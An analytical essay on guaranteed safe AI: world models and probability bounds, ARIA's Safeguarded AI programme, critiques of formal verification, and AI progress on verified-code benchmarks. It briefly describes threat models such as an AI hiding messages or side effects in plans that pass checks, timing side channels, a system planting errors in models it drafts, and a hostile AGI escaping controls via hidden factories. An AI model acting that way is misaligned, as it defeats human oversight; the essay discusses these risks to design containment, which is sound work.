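But real pumps fail. Suppose the reactor has two pumps, either of which can cool it alone, and each has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being out of action in any given minute. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are out in the same minute is at most one in 100 million. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance of this happening during a year is at most about 0.5 per cent. The guarantee is now an upper limit on a probability, but it still depends on the world model.

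The model could be wrong in ways that nobody put into it. A contaminated ingredient might make the reaction run faster than 9 degrees a minute, or a power cut might stop both pumps at once. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe in the model will stay safe for $n$ steps with a probability of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Adding the chance $\delta$ that both pumps fail gives

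$$P(\text{overheating}) \le \delta + 1 - (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the limit for a year is about 41 per cent, nearly all of it from possible errors in the model. The reactor may be much safer than that, because many errors would be harmless, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

$\epsilon$ would have to be about one in 500 million to bring the model's contribution below 0.1 per cent a year. No proof can supply that figure. If engineers relied only on records of the plant and treated each minute as independent, they would need about 3,000 years without an error to be 95 per cent confident of it. The proof removes the need to test the network, but engineers would face the same difficulty in testing the model.

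Engineers can reduce $\epsilon$ by using more cautious assumptions in the model. If the fastest rise they have ever measured is 3 degrees a minute, assuming 9 leaves a wide margin, and the proof still works. Assuming 20 would be safer, but the program would have to start cooling at 130 degrees, and the plant might produce less. Engineers can also use several models. If experts give one model a 99 per cent chance of being right, and the verifier proves a limit of 0.5 per cent under that model but can prove nothing under the only alternative, the overall limit is about 1.5 per cent.

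Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong. A rise of 12 degrees in a minute would contradict the reactor's model, and a monitor could then hand control to a simple backup that stops the flow of ingredients. A backup is needed because switching off a controller can be dangerous, as in a moving car. They also suggest running a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless someone verifies it again. For the reactor, a one-day period reduces the model's contribution to about 0.14 per cent, but 365 such days add up to the same 41 per cent unless people use what they learn to improve the model.

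### How much the position has changed

Tegmark and Omohundro had called proof the only path to guaranteed safety, but Dalrymple and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. Another route might be to extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove things about it directly, without a separate world model. They think a readable world model may often be easier to obtain than a readable policy, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. They consider testing inadequate for the most dangerous systems but want it funded alongside formal methods, since nobody knows when such systems will arrive.

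The broader definition weakens the word "guarantee" because it includes estimates that would approach the right answer given unlimited computing time. Such an estimate may be too low at any given moment, so a regulator would be wrong to treat it as an upper limit. Only the higher verifier levels avoid this problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that an AI system able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That seems right, but a model inside an AI system may be far too large for people to audit, and people need one they can trust. They also reply, more persuasively, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the reactor example, a critic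 can point to the assumption that the pumps fail independently and ask whether a power cut could stop them together.

### Projects to prepare for better tools

In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) later proposed 14 projects to put the approach into practice. They expected AI to improve so quickly that building verified systems by hand would be a poor use of time. A team might spend a year on safe software for an industrial process that an AI tool could produce in an afternoon two years later. They recommended instead preparing what such tools would need, above all precise specifications, and having plans ready for when a serious AI-powered attack creates demand for them.

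Several projects would build shared foundations. One would create a library of specifications that engineers could reuse and combine. Another would translate between the formal languages used for mathematics and for software, so that a Dafny programmer could use theorems that mathematicians had proved in Lean. Goldhaber and Omohundro also wanted formal descriptions of machine-learning methods, cryptography and each branch of engineering, with the engineering descriptions grounded in physics.

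Other proposed projects would demonstrate the approach on something small, such as tamper-evident sensors, secure memory, a provably secure camera system or "digital twins", which are detailed simulations of real systems. One proposal was for a mechanical lock that nobody could pick. Its designers would have to model the lock and every mechanical way of picking it, then prove that none of them would work.

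One commenter, who had declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper, called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach". He offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that nobody would design and make one by the end of 2026. He also offered to bet against useful proved bounds for machine-learning methods, because the chips that run them don't always do arithmetic the same way. One of the paper's co-authors replied that he would like to take the bet. The lock is a good test because it has a short specification and few parts, so almost all of the difficulty lies in the world model.

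Another commenter asked how proofs about voting systems and prediction markets would stop an AI-designed bioweapon. Omohundro replied that the modest aims were only for the first stage, and that later protections would need to be built on verified hardware and software. In the essay's optimistic scenario, groups would adapt an open AI model in 2025 to write verified software, and the world's software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. By May 2026, AI had become much better at writing software, but according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the ability to verify that software had not kept pace.

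### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, was describing Safeguarded AI, the most substantial attempt to build the framework. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to the programme, which began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted system that would let another AI system act only when a proof showed that the action met a specification. Dalrymple hoped that demonstrating this in important industries would persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

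The programme had three parts. The first would create the mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, whose teams had to define languages that people and, later, AI systems could use to write the models, specifications and proofs. The second part would give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The third would apply the results. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams had joined this third part.

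ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant for the £18 million. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools.

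ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explained that it had meant the programme to show that using AI through a gatekeeper was much less risky than using it through a general-purpose chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not release the most dangerous AI openly, but ARIA concluded that they would. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally capable system without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to attacks.

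Ammann replaced Dalrymple as programme director in spring 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the change as normal for an agency that appoints directors for about three years. Ammann's revised plan keeps much of the 2024 framework. A specification can still limit the probability of harm, here relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Physical systems remain a later aim, and researchers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. Nobody could write down an invariant as simple as the reactor's for something as complicated as a power grid, so Ammann wants AI to search for a mathematical function that plays the same role and a small, trusted program to check it.

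For now, funding is going to software. ARIA has chosen eight projects, which share £22 million, to find out whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people use. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA has also invited further teams to work in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break what they build, which tests the assumptions as well as the proofs.

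Results outside software are still preliminary. ARIA highlights a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and is now testing possible uses with companies. ARIA attributes its change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any failure of world models. But the change means the programme will first test the framework where the environment is easiest to describe, and ARIA has cancelled the funding round that would have taken the approach further into physical systems.

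## Whether proofs can cover the physical world

While ARIA's programme was getting under way, critics were disputing whether anyone could prove much about the world outside a computer. In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that researchers would not soon obtain strong guarantees against the AI threats that worry people most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, made a similar case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann considered these the two most substantive critiques she knew of and answered them in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

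Neither critic opposes formal verification. Hatfield-Dodds, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, not his employer, said he liked it and wanted it to be one approach among several. Dickson expects it to keep making critical software more reliable. They object to claims about the effects of software on people and things.

### What engineers proved about a Mars lander

Dickson points out that nobody has proofs of this kind for machines already in use, such as a proof that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make smallpox or that a drone will not crash. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if AI posed no danger, so he thinks some would exist by now if they were practical.

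The closest examples he finds cover only software. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the program that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This assured them that the program would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not prove anything about the descent itself, or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that, according to one analysis, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

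His other comparison is with self-driving cars, which resemble the systems that Tegmark and Omohundro want to verify in that they rely on machine learning, lives depend on them, and developers have spent heavily on them. Developers use formal verification only to check properties of the car's internal model of its surroundings. That model is a rough approximation, and nobody sells a car with a proof that it will not crash.

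One commenter offered a counterexample from aviation. In 2015, researchers published a formal verification of ACAS X, a system that tells aircraft how to avoid colliding. The commenter said ACAS X was now in use. The proof went further than PropCheck because it concerned the motion of aircraft. But the researchers covered only part of the problem and assumed that aircraft would respond correctly to instructions and have no mechanical faults.

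Omohundro accepted that the rarity of formal methods was some evidence of serious obstacles. He argued that it was weak evidence about the future, because AI would soon make proofs much easier to produce and attacks much more dangerous. The effort required probably explains why so little ordinary software has been verified, given that seL4 took about 20 person-years. It explains less in the case of drones, because even if proofs took no effort, someone would still have to describe the wind, the battery and the people below.

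### Moving the problem into the world model

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. Errors can enter between any two of them. In his view, the 2024 framework's world model only moves the problem, because a developer now has to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather the developer spent that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter.

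Ammann agrees that every guarantee concerns a model and that no model is perfect. She replies that the model has to be sound, meaning it contains no false statements, but does not have to be complete, meaning it contains every true one. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Engineers therefore want a sound overapproximation, a model that allows for everything that can happen and perhaps for much that can't.

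Suppose a neural network drives a car at up to 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. From top speed, the car needs $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A small program checks the road ahead every tenth of a second. If at least 42 metres are clear, the program leaves the network in control, because the car will travel at most 2 metres before the next check and still have at least 40 metres left. Otherwise, the program brakes. As long as 40 metres are clear at the start and nothing enters the road, the car never hits anything, however long it drives and whatever the network outputs.

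This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees about the physical world would hold only for short periods. The program looks ahead a tenth of a second plus the time it takes to stop, but the guarantee has no time limit. Ammann describes a similar design, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety.

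The example also shows that the guarantee can be false if the model leaves out real conditions, and useless if the model allows for too many. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 2.5 metres per second every second. The car would then need 80 metres to stop, and it would crash even though the proof was correct. The engineer could assume ice everywhere and a braking rate of 1, but then the car would need 202 clear metres to keep going at top speed, which it would rarely have in a city. If the model also allowed a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked vehicle, the car might never be allowed to move.

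The commenter who had offered to bet against the unpickable lock called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models were feasible. Ammann's main illustration is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. It learned to beat most people even though the simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with just three extra springs. The example shows that a crude model can be good enough for a task, but it doesn't settle whether useful sound models are feasible because, as Ammann says, nobody had proved a limit on the model's error. The stakes were also low, since an error that loses the robot a point harms no one.

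She also relies on the monitor and backup that the 2024 framework recommends. The same commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really believed they had a guarantee. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But the word "guarantee" does deserve criticism, because it suggests that nothing remains to be tested. A monitor may also detect an error too late, for example if it detects a wet road only when the car brakes.

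Attackers can look for errors of this kind. Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip, and attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. Omohundro thinks only AI and formal methods can solve this problem. He wants a formal model of the electrical effect, and programs that provably never access memory in the patterns that cause it. Researchers could build such a model now that they know about the effect, but a proof written before its discovery would have left it out.

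Dickson also objects that a buyer might check the proof for a DNA synthesis machine and still not know whether their machine is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine running it at all. He concludes that physical guarantees would require continuous, intrusive inspections. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular device, but she agrees that people would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

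### Estimates, limits and determined attackers

Dickson says he would not object to researchers who wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks most of them are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the 2024 framework, which aims for a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann likewise says that complete certainty and an estimate are not the only options, since a proved limit like the one for the reactor is neither.

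Dickson answered that the exciting results would need near-certainty anyway. If each request to a DNA machine had a 1 per cent chance of getting a dangerous virus past the safeguards, an attacker who made 100 independent requests would succeed with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63 per cent. With a limit of one in a million per request, that probability would fall to about 0.01 per cent.

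The framework doesn't guarantee perfection, but it needs very low limits for the worst harms. Dickson suspects that proving even a weak limit would take nearly as much modelling as proving a strong one, since either would require detailed simulations of the AI system and its surroundings. This may well be true of harms that work through human biology or human decisions, but it isn't true of every system. The car's guarantee required no simulation of the network and very little information about the road.

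### From the laws of physics to a bridge

According to Dickson, physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of formal rules. Omohundro replied that physics does. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together account for everything in ordinary experience. The claim covers energies up to about $10^{11}$ electronvolts, far above the fewer than 10 involved in a chemical bond. Omohundro added that each branch of engineering has its own models, supported by experiments and physical theory, and that researchers have begun to translate such models into formal languages.

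One commenter offered to bet that the claim about physics was wrong. He argued that nobody can calculate what the Standard Model implies for turbulence or for most manufacturing processes, so nobody would notice if it conflicted with them. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, adjust them to fit measurements, and build in large margins to cover what the approximations leave out. A person who knew only the fundamental theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the unusual forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

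Another commenter, who had worked on simulations of molecules, defended Omohundro on the physics. He expected that the known equations would give the right freezing point for water on a computer with unlimited power, and said physicists generally know what each simplification omits. But he said he probably agreed with the sceptic about formal verification. A third commenter pointed out that Carroll's claim concerns the fundamental laws, and that anyone verifying a machine would still have to rely on approximations. That seems right, because knowing the laws helps a verifier only if someone can derive a useful limit from them.

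Sometimes this is easy. A commenter objected that complex systems become unpredictable even when their laws are known, and Omohundro replied that simulation isn't the only way to prove something about the future. He gave the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys

$$m\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} = -kx,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $k$ is the stiffness of the spring and $x$ is the distance from rest. It follows that the total energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$, never changes. The first term cannot be negative, so $x$ can never exceed $\sqrt{2E/k}$. With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 10 centimetres forever, and nobody has to calculate its path. Friction only takes energy away, so the limit survives it. It does not survive someone pushing the weight.

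The energy serves as an invariant, and engineers can look for similar quantities in the machines they design. The commenter doubted that a mind built from neural networks has an invariant this simple. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but said that people could still constrain them and prove that they stay within those constraints.

He also pointed to the world's roughly five million bridges, which rarely collapse, because engineers follow good rules. If the rules were in a formal language, an AI system could design a bridge and prove that it had followed them, and anyone could check the proof. The commenter who had offered the bet about physics replied that engineers wrote those rules for people who want the bridge to stand, and that he thought he could design one that followed the rules and fell down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice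 would probably not withstand powerful adversaries. He still saw value in letting people check whether a designer had followed the rules, instead of having to trust the designer.

The collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024 led to another disagreement. A container ship lost electrical power, drifted and hit a pier, killing six people. Omohundro thought that better-designed systems could prevent such accidents. One commenter asked how anyone would prove that a ship will not lose power. A proof from basic physics is impossibly hard, while a proof from a circuit diagram is trivial because a power source in a diagram never fails. No level of detail in between is obviously right, and an attacker may exploit whatever the engineer leaves out. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent every physical failure, but that engineers can limit how likely failures are, how much damage they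 do and how easily an attacker can cause them.

### Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless

Dickson's main example of a threat too complex to model is an artificial virus, the same threat Tegmark and Omohundro used as an example. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate years of its interaction with a whole human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single "minimal" cell, which has about two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one and did not interact, simulating one body for a year would take about a billion billion times as much computation as that simulation did.

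The simulation would also need to start from accurate data about a body. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a fragment of brain tissue about a millionth the size of a human brain. The mapping took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people had to help correct by hand. A whole brain mapped at the same level of detail would fill about 1.4 million petabytes.

Hatfield-Dodds reached the same conclusion more bluntly. He said that requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove their products safe for humans was like asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". By his account, about 40 per cent of the RNA in people is unknown, and some recently discovered RNA in the gut assembles itself into rectangles for reasons nobody understands. A proof would also have to deal with quantum chemistry.

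Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed such a thing. In their proposal, a biosafety board would decide which sequences were safe and sign them cryptographically, and the synthesiser would provably make nothing else. Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than its proponents had made, since one of their examples was a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

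The complaint is partly fair. In their scenario of a bioterrorist attack, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI system would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped to limit the risk of harmful uses of a synthesis machine, which requires some way of judging what a sequence might do. The critics read these passages literally. The version that Omohundro defended is much more practical, but its proof concerns signatures and locks, so people still have to judge the biology.

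The gate's strictness depends on the kind of list it uses. If the machine refuses only exact matches to a list of known pathogens, an attacker can get past it by changing one letter, and a genome of 30,000 letters has 90,000 such variants. A list of approved sequences avoids this, but researchers would have to wait for the board's approval before making anything new. The board would also have to consider whether someone could join several approved fragments into something dangerous.

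Ammann defends a more ambitious version. She argues that researchers could show that a virus cannot infect people without predicting details such as how many times a patient will cough. A virus has to enter a cell, so they could model each pairing of a protein that the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus in, it cannot infect humans. Because the test overapproximates the set of dangerous viruses, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

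Suppose a virus encodes 30 proteins and human cells display 5,000. Researchers would have to model 150,000 small interactions, which is an enormous job but far less work than simulating a body. Every model would have to be sound, because wrongly ruling out a single interaction could let a dangerous virus through. The test also covers only one way of doing harm. Dickson had already mentioned that someone might use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence into a person's cells, and a sequence could also encode a poison. Ammann sees the test as the beginning of a larger system. Laboratories would prepare an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein, synthesis machines would not make any sequence for which no antibody was possible, and monitors would watch for outbreaks. She says this is beyond current capabilities in various ways.

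### Proving that a program harms nothing else

Harm is hard to specify even where everything is digital. One commenter on Dickson's essay, a supporter of proof-carrying code, distinguished proving that a program does what it should from proving that it won't damage anything else. A programmer can prove, for example, that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once and, with more work, that no input will make it misbehave.

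His example was an old version of MySQL, a common database program, running on a server on the internet. Suppose this version has an unknown flaw that makes it fail after a certain series of ordinary requests. To prove that a new program will never send that series, someone would have to know about the flaw or have a complete description of the server. The same is true of every other machine the program might contact. The programmer could rule out all harm by forbidding the program to communicate, but then it would be of little use. The commenter added that the same problem is much harder in biology, because a computer's behaviour can at least be reproduced exactly.

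Dickson makes a similar point about misinformation. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind the world model should include. Misinformation is also hard to define, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context.

Ammann largely concedes this point. She doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because language is too open to specify safety formally. She also thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. In her view, it works best where scientific understanding is good and small disturbances don't quickly grow into large ones, as in managing power grids and supply chains. There the specification can list states to avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without defining harm in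 general.

Even in such settings, a capable AI system could hide a message or a harmful side effect in a plan that passes every check. To prevent this, Ammann would require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If 1,024 solutions were acceptable, the choice among them could convey ten bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. She would allow a few bits where uniqueness is too strict a requirement.

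This is a clever way to avoid modelling human psychology, but it excludes most of what people use AI for. Few useful documents, designs or programs are the only correct answer to a question. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks with provably unique solutions. Another noted that a system might also send information by how long it takes to answer.

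### Whether AI can supply the models in time

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to do most of the work. Dickson agrees that AI will get better at finding proofs, but he thinks the earlier tasks of building the model, collecting the data and writing the specification are harder. An AGI would by definition be about as good as a human expert, and human experts have already put millions of hours into these problems. He concludes that only superintelligence would help decisively, and by then the danger would already have arrived.

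His inference from human-level ability is weak. A million copies of an expert-level system, working around the clock, would put in 24 million hours a day. That would help greatly with some of the work, such as turning textbooks into formal models, but other work has to wait for measurements. More copies would not make a cell grow faster, and they could not read unwritten facts about a factory. The ARIA-funded team that modelled pharmaceutical supply chains had to interview the people who work in them.

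Ammann expects AI assistants to help well before superintelligence by drafting parts of a model, suggesting corrections and finding surprising consequences that reveal a mistake. She doesn't want to automate the process completely, because an untrustworthy system could put errors into the model on purpose. People would have to be able to read and audit the result. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the models can grow only as fast as people can audit them. She accepts that people can reasonably disagree about how much AI will help and how soon.

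### Protecting the targets instead of predicting the harm

A commenter asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro described a narrower aim: "I'm focused on making sure our infrastructure is safe against AI attacks." He wanted software without security holes, cryptography that can't be broken mathematically, hardware that leaks no secrets and social institutions that resist manipulation. He said that he and Tegmark mainly wanted to use proof for mundane things like these, and that critics were attacking "magical" uses, such as deciding which DNA is safe or detecting bad thoughts in a neural network.

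For software, this largely answers the MySQL objection, because it reverses what has to be proved. To show that one program $p$ harms no system, a verifier must establish

$$\text{for every system } s,\ p \text{ does not harm } s,$$

which requires a description of every system in the world. To show that one system $s$ resists every program, the verifier must establish

$$\text{for every program } p,\ p \text{ does not harm } s,$$

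which requires a description of $s$ alone. If the owners of every important server proved the second statement about their own machines, nobody would need to prove the first about each new AI system, at least as far as those servers were concerned. Dickson would probably welcome much of this. He himself recommends verifying the software that runs power stations and water treatment plants.

Replacing a system with one that is easier to verify works less well for things that people didn't design. An engineer can do this with a database, but nobody can do it with the human immune system or a voter. For biology, Omohundro proposes controlling the machines that make dangerous things, which again raises Dickson's questions about hardware, tampering and whether the device matches its proof. Omohundro also wants to protect social institutions from manipulation, which seems to require the kind of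 human model that Ammann considers unsuitable for the provable-safety approach.

The narrower aim also covers fewer AI systems. In the 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped to constrain any AI system, however intelligent, while Ammann limits guaranteed safe AI to systems that are dangerous but cannot yet discover and exploit new physical principles by calculation alone. She describes it as a way to contain such systems and get useful work out of them, not as a complete solution to AI risk. One researcher who works on the approach said he could almost accept that it "isn't about AI at all", but about checking code from extremely powerful programmers who happen to be AIs. He thought Dickson might be satisfied to hear that the approach was one imperfect layer of protection among several.

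Secure infrastructure would make it harder for an AI system to seize what people have built, but the system might not need to. The commenter who had asked about the brain suggested that a hostile AGI could set up its own factories underground or in space and expand them with self-replicating machines. Omohundro called the possibility of a hidden AI "potentially huge". He hoped that every AI system would eventually have to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the greatest risk would come before that existed.

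## How well AI now writes verified software

Critics and supporters of provable safety agree that it is easiest to apply to software. Even there, the 2023 plan depends on AI to write the proofs, since few programs are worth the effort that people put into seL4's proof. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would soon make such work take little effort. Researchers have tested this prediction with two kinds of task. In a verification task, the AI system has to prove that an existing program meets its specification. In a vericoding task, the system gets only the specification and has to write both the program and the proof.

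### Proving that existing programs are correct

In 2024, the best language model could verify about two-thirds of a large set of short programs. Loughridge, Ahrenbach, Tegmark and colleagues (2024) collected 782 Dafny programs for their paper *DafnyBench*. The programs averaged about 68 lines, and most came from public code on GitHub. The researchers deleted each program's hints, the invariants and intermediate claims that guide Dafny's verifier. A language model had to put them back without knowing where they had been. It had ten attempts and saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. An attempt didn't count if the model changed the specification or told Dafny to skip the proof.

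Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 67.8 per cent of the programs. Dafny could verify 26.9 per cent of them without hints, so the model solved roughly 56 per cent of those that needed hints. The best models succeeded on about 54 per cent at the first attempt and gained little after the fifth, which suggests that they couldn't make much use of the error messages. They also did worse on longer programs.

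In a talk in November 2025, Tegmark said that success on this task had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The first figure is the best single model's score, but the second counts every program that at least one of several models verified. The best single model in the new test, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 89 per cent, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). The new test kept *DafnyBench*'s prompts and rules, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that contributed to the test. Newer models may have seen some of the GitHub programs in training, a risk that Loughridge and colleagues had pointed out. Even so, the best single model's failure rate fell from 32 to 11 per cent in little more than a year, which is rapid progress.

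### Writing the program and the proof together

Bursuc and colleagues, who include Tegmark, work at MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation, an organisation that builds tools for verified software. Their vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus, a tool for verifying programs in the language Rust. The team drew on ordinary programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software libraries. AI systems translated many of the specifications from one language to another. After automated checks, 10,868 specifications remained.

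One task asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification defines the value of such a list and requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the two inputs in value. The AI system must work out how to carry digits and prove that its method always gives the right sum. Most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code.

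Nine models tried the tasks without special training. Each had five attempts per task, or ten for a set of tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, and received the error messages between attempts. An attempt succeeded if the proof checker accepted it and a separate script found no known tricks, such as a command to assume the claim instead of proving it.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
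|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

(These figures leave out 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, on which GPT-5 scored 38.0 per cent.)

Tegmark's figures of 82, 44 and 27 per cent come from the last column, which combines the results of all nine models. Combining them is reasonable for vericoding, because a developer can run all nine on the same task and keep any program whose proof the checker accepts. But no single model came close to the combined figures.

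Dafny is the easiest language because it leaves the least for the AI system to prove. An automated solver does most of the reasoning, so the model only has to supply the program and the hints. Dafny's integers also have no size limit. Verus uses a solver too, but numbers in Rust have a fixed size, so the model must also show that no calculation produces a number too large to store. Verus is also newer than Dafny, and models have seen less of it. In Lean, the model usually has to direct the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. Their test also showed a model the state of its proof only five times, while a person writing Lean sees it constantly.

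Poor translations explain part of the gap, especially for Verus, but not all of it. *AlgoVeri* (2026) gave models matching specifications in all three languages and still found Dafny the easiest.

AI did worst in Lean, the language that best suited the 2023 plan. The plan relies on a proof checker small enough for people to trust. Lean checks each proof with a small core program called a kernel, and people can export the proof and check it independently, as Lean's chief architect, de Moura, points out in *Lean* (2026). Anyone who accepts a Dafny proof, by contrast, has to trust the verifier and the solver behind it, both of which are large programs.

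### Lean catches up

That changed within a year. Yao (2026) retested 423 of the Lean specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0 per cent of them when given search access to Lean's mathematical library and up to 50 model calls per task. Under a procedure close to the original one, with extended reasoning switched off, the leading American models did about as well as their predecessors. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving the models tools and more chances to correct themselves.

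An Amazon-led team went further with EasyProver, which it built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model without additional training (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*). A main agent divides the goal and starts other agents, each of which works on its own copy of the project and can start more. An agent may spend dozens of steps on an intermediate result, or lemma, and then return only the lemma, so its failed attempts don't clutter the main agent's memory. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped that AI would learn to divide proofs into parts like this.

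EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark, meaning that it proved each program either correct or incorrect. In mid-2025 the best model had proved only 3.6 per cent of the tasks in a single attempt, according to the newsletter *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ganguly and colleagues report that another company, Harmonic, had earlier settled 183 tasks, but only 160 of them with proofs of correctness. The correctness statements in the other 23 tasks, 12 per cent of the benchmark, were therefore false as written.

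Because existing tests had become too easy, Ganguly and colleagues made a harder one. An AI system wrote solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translated them into Lean. Another AI system then wrote statements about the translated programs for EasyProver to prove. The proofs had to deal with details that a mathematician would ignore, such as whether a number fits into 32 bits or whether a loop reads past the end of a list. With 30 minutes for each statement, EasyProver proved 1,054 of the 2,000 statements (52.7 per cent). It proved 84.1 per cent of the statements about unusual inputs, but only 31.0 per cent of those that set out everything a program must do. It left nearly all the rest unresolved, so nobody knows how many of them are true.

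Models without such an elaborate system around them do worse on C, the language of most operating systems. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models on producing verified versions of 303 C functions. The verifier accepted 31.4 per cent of the results. The models did better when given the intended behaviour as a formal specification (39.9 per cent) than in ordinary language (24.6 per cent).

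### From theorems to whole systems

AI has made even faster progress in mathematics. In August 2025, the best score that Bursuc and colleagues cited on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, was just over 50 per cent. In 2026, EasyProver proved 669 of the benchmark's 672 problems and all six from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training, but its proofs are valid either way.

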